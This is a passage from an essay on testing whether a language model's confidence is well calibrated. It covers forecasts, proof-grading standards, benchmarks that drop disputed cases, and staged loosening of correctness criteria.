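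A third option is to test the model on forecasts. The model can't have seen the outcome in training if the event hasn't happened yet, and forecasting, like many questions of judgment, often requires weighing conflicting evidence. But the results can take months or years to arrive. Errors in forecasts also tend to be correlated. Three hundred predictions about one election amount to far fewer than 300 independent cases, so the 3/n limit doesn't apply to them.

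### Questions without a sharp criterion

If a model's confidence proved accurate on kinds of proofs, programs and forecasts it hadn't trained on, that would be much better evidence about its confidence on long, difficult work than any record on birthplaces. The model couldn't achieve that accuracy just by recognizing familiar names. Such results would be weaker evidence about its confidence on whether a hospital should close a ward or whether a contract is fair, because people may disagree about what would make an answer right even when they agree on the facts.

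Some of this disagreement exists in mathematics too. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses two written standards for judging proofs. Under the standard for olympiad solutions, leaving out a difficult but necessary argument is a serious fault. Under the standard for expert-level proofs, the same omission is minor if the proof states the missing claim and gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has found a reason the route fails. A model that is 90% sure its proof is correct could be well calibrated by one standard and overconfident by the other.

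Researchers often deal with disagreement by leaving out the disputed cases. To build a test of proof checking, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) started with 39 refereed solutions from First Proof's second batch. It dropped the solutions from one of the four AI systems, then kept only the 16 on which the referees agreed. If each system submitted about ten solutions, the referees disagreed on nearly half of those from the other three. Leaving these out gives a cleaner answer key, but a good score on the test doesn't show how well a checker would do on the disputed proofs, which are the closest to questions of judgment.

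An overseer could ask the model to predict what share of a panel of experts would accept its answer, then score that prediction against the panel's judgments. A model that predicts this well would be useful. But it would be predicting what the experts accept, and it could do that perfectly while sharing their mistakes.

Researchers could also loosen the criterion for correctness in stages. They might train a model's confidence on computer-checked proofs, test it on proofs where the referees agreed, and then compare it with the referees' votes on disputed proofs. If the confidence became uninformative as soon as people replaced the computer as judges, researchers would have little reason to trust it on the hospital ward question. If it stayed informative through all three stages, they would have more reason to trust it on other contested questions, though mathematicians who dispute a proof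 still have far more standards in common than people who dispute a ward closure.
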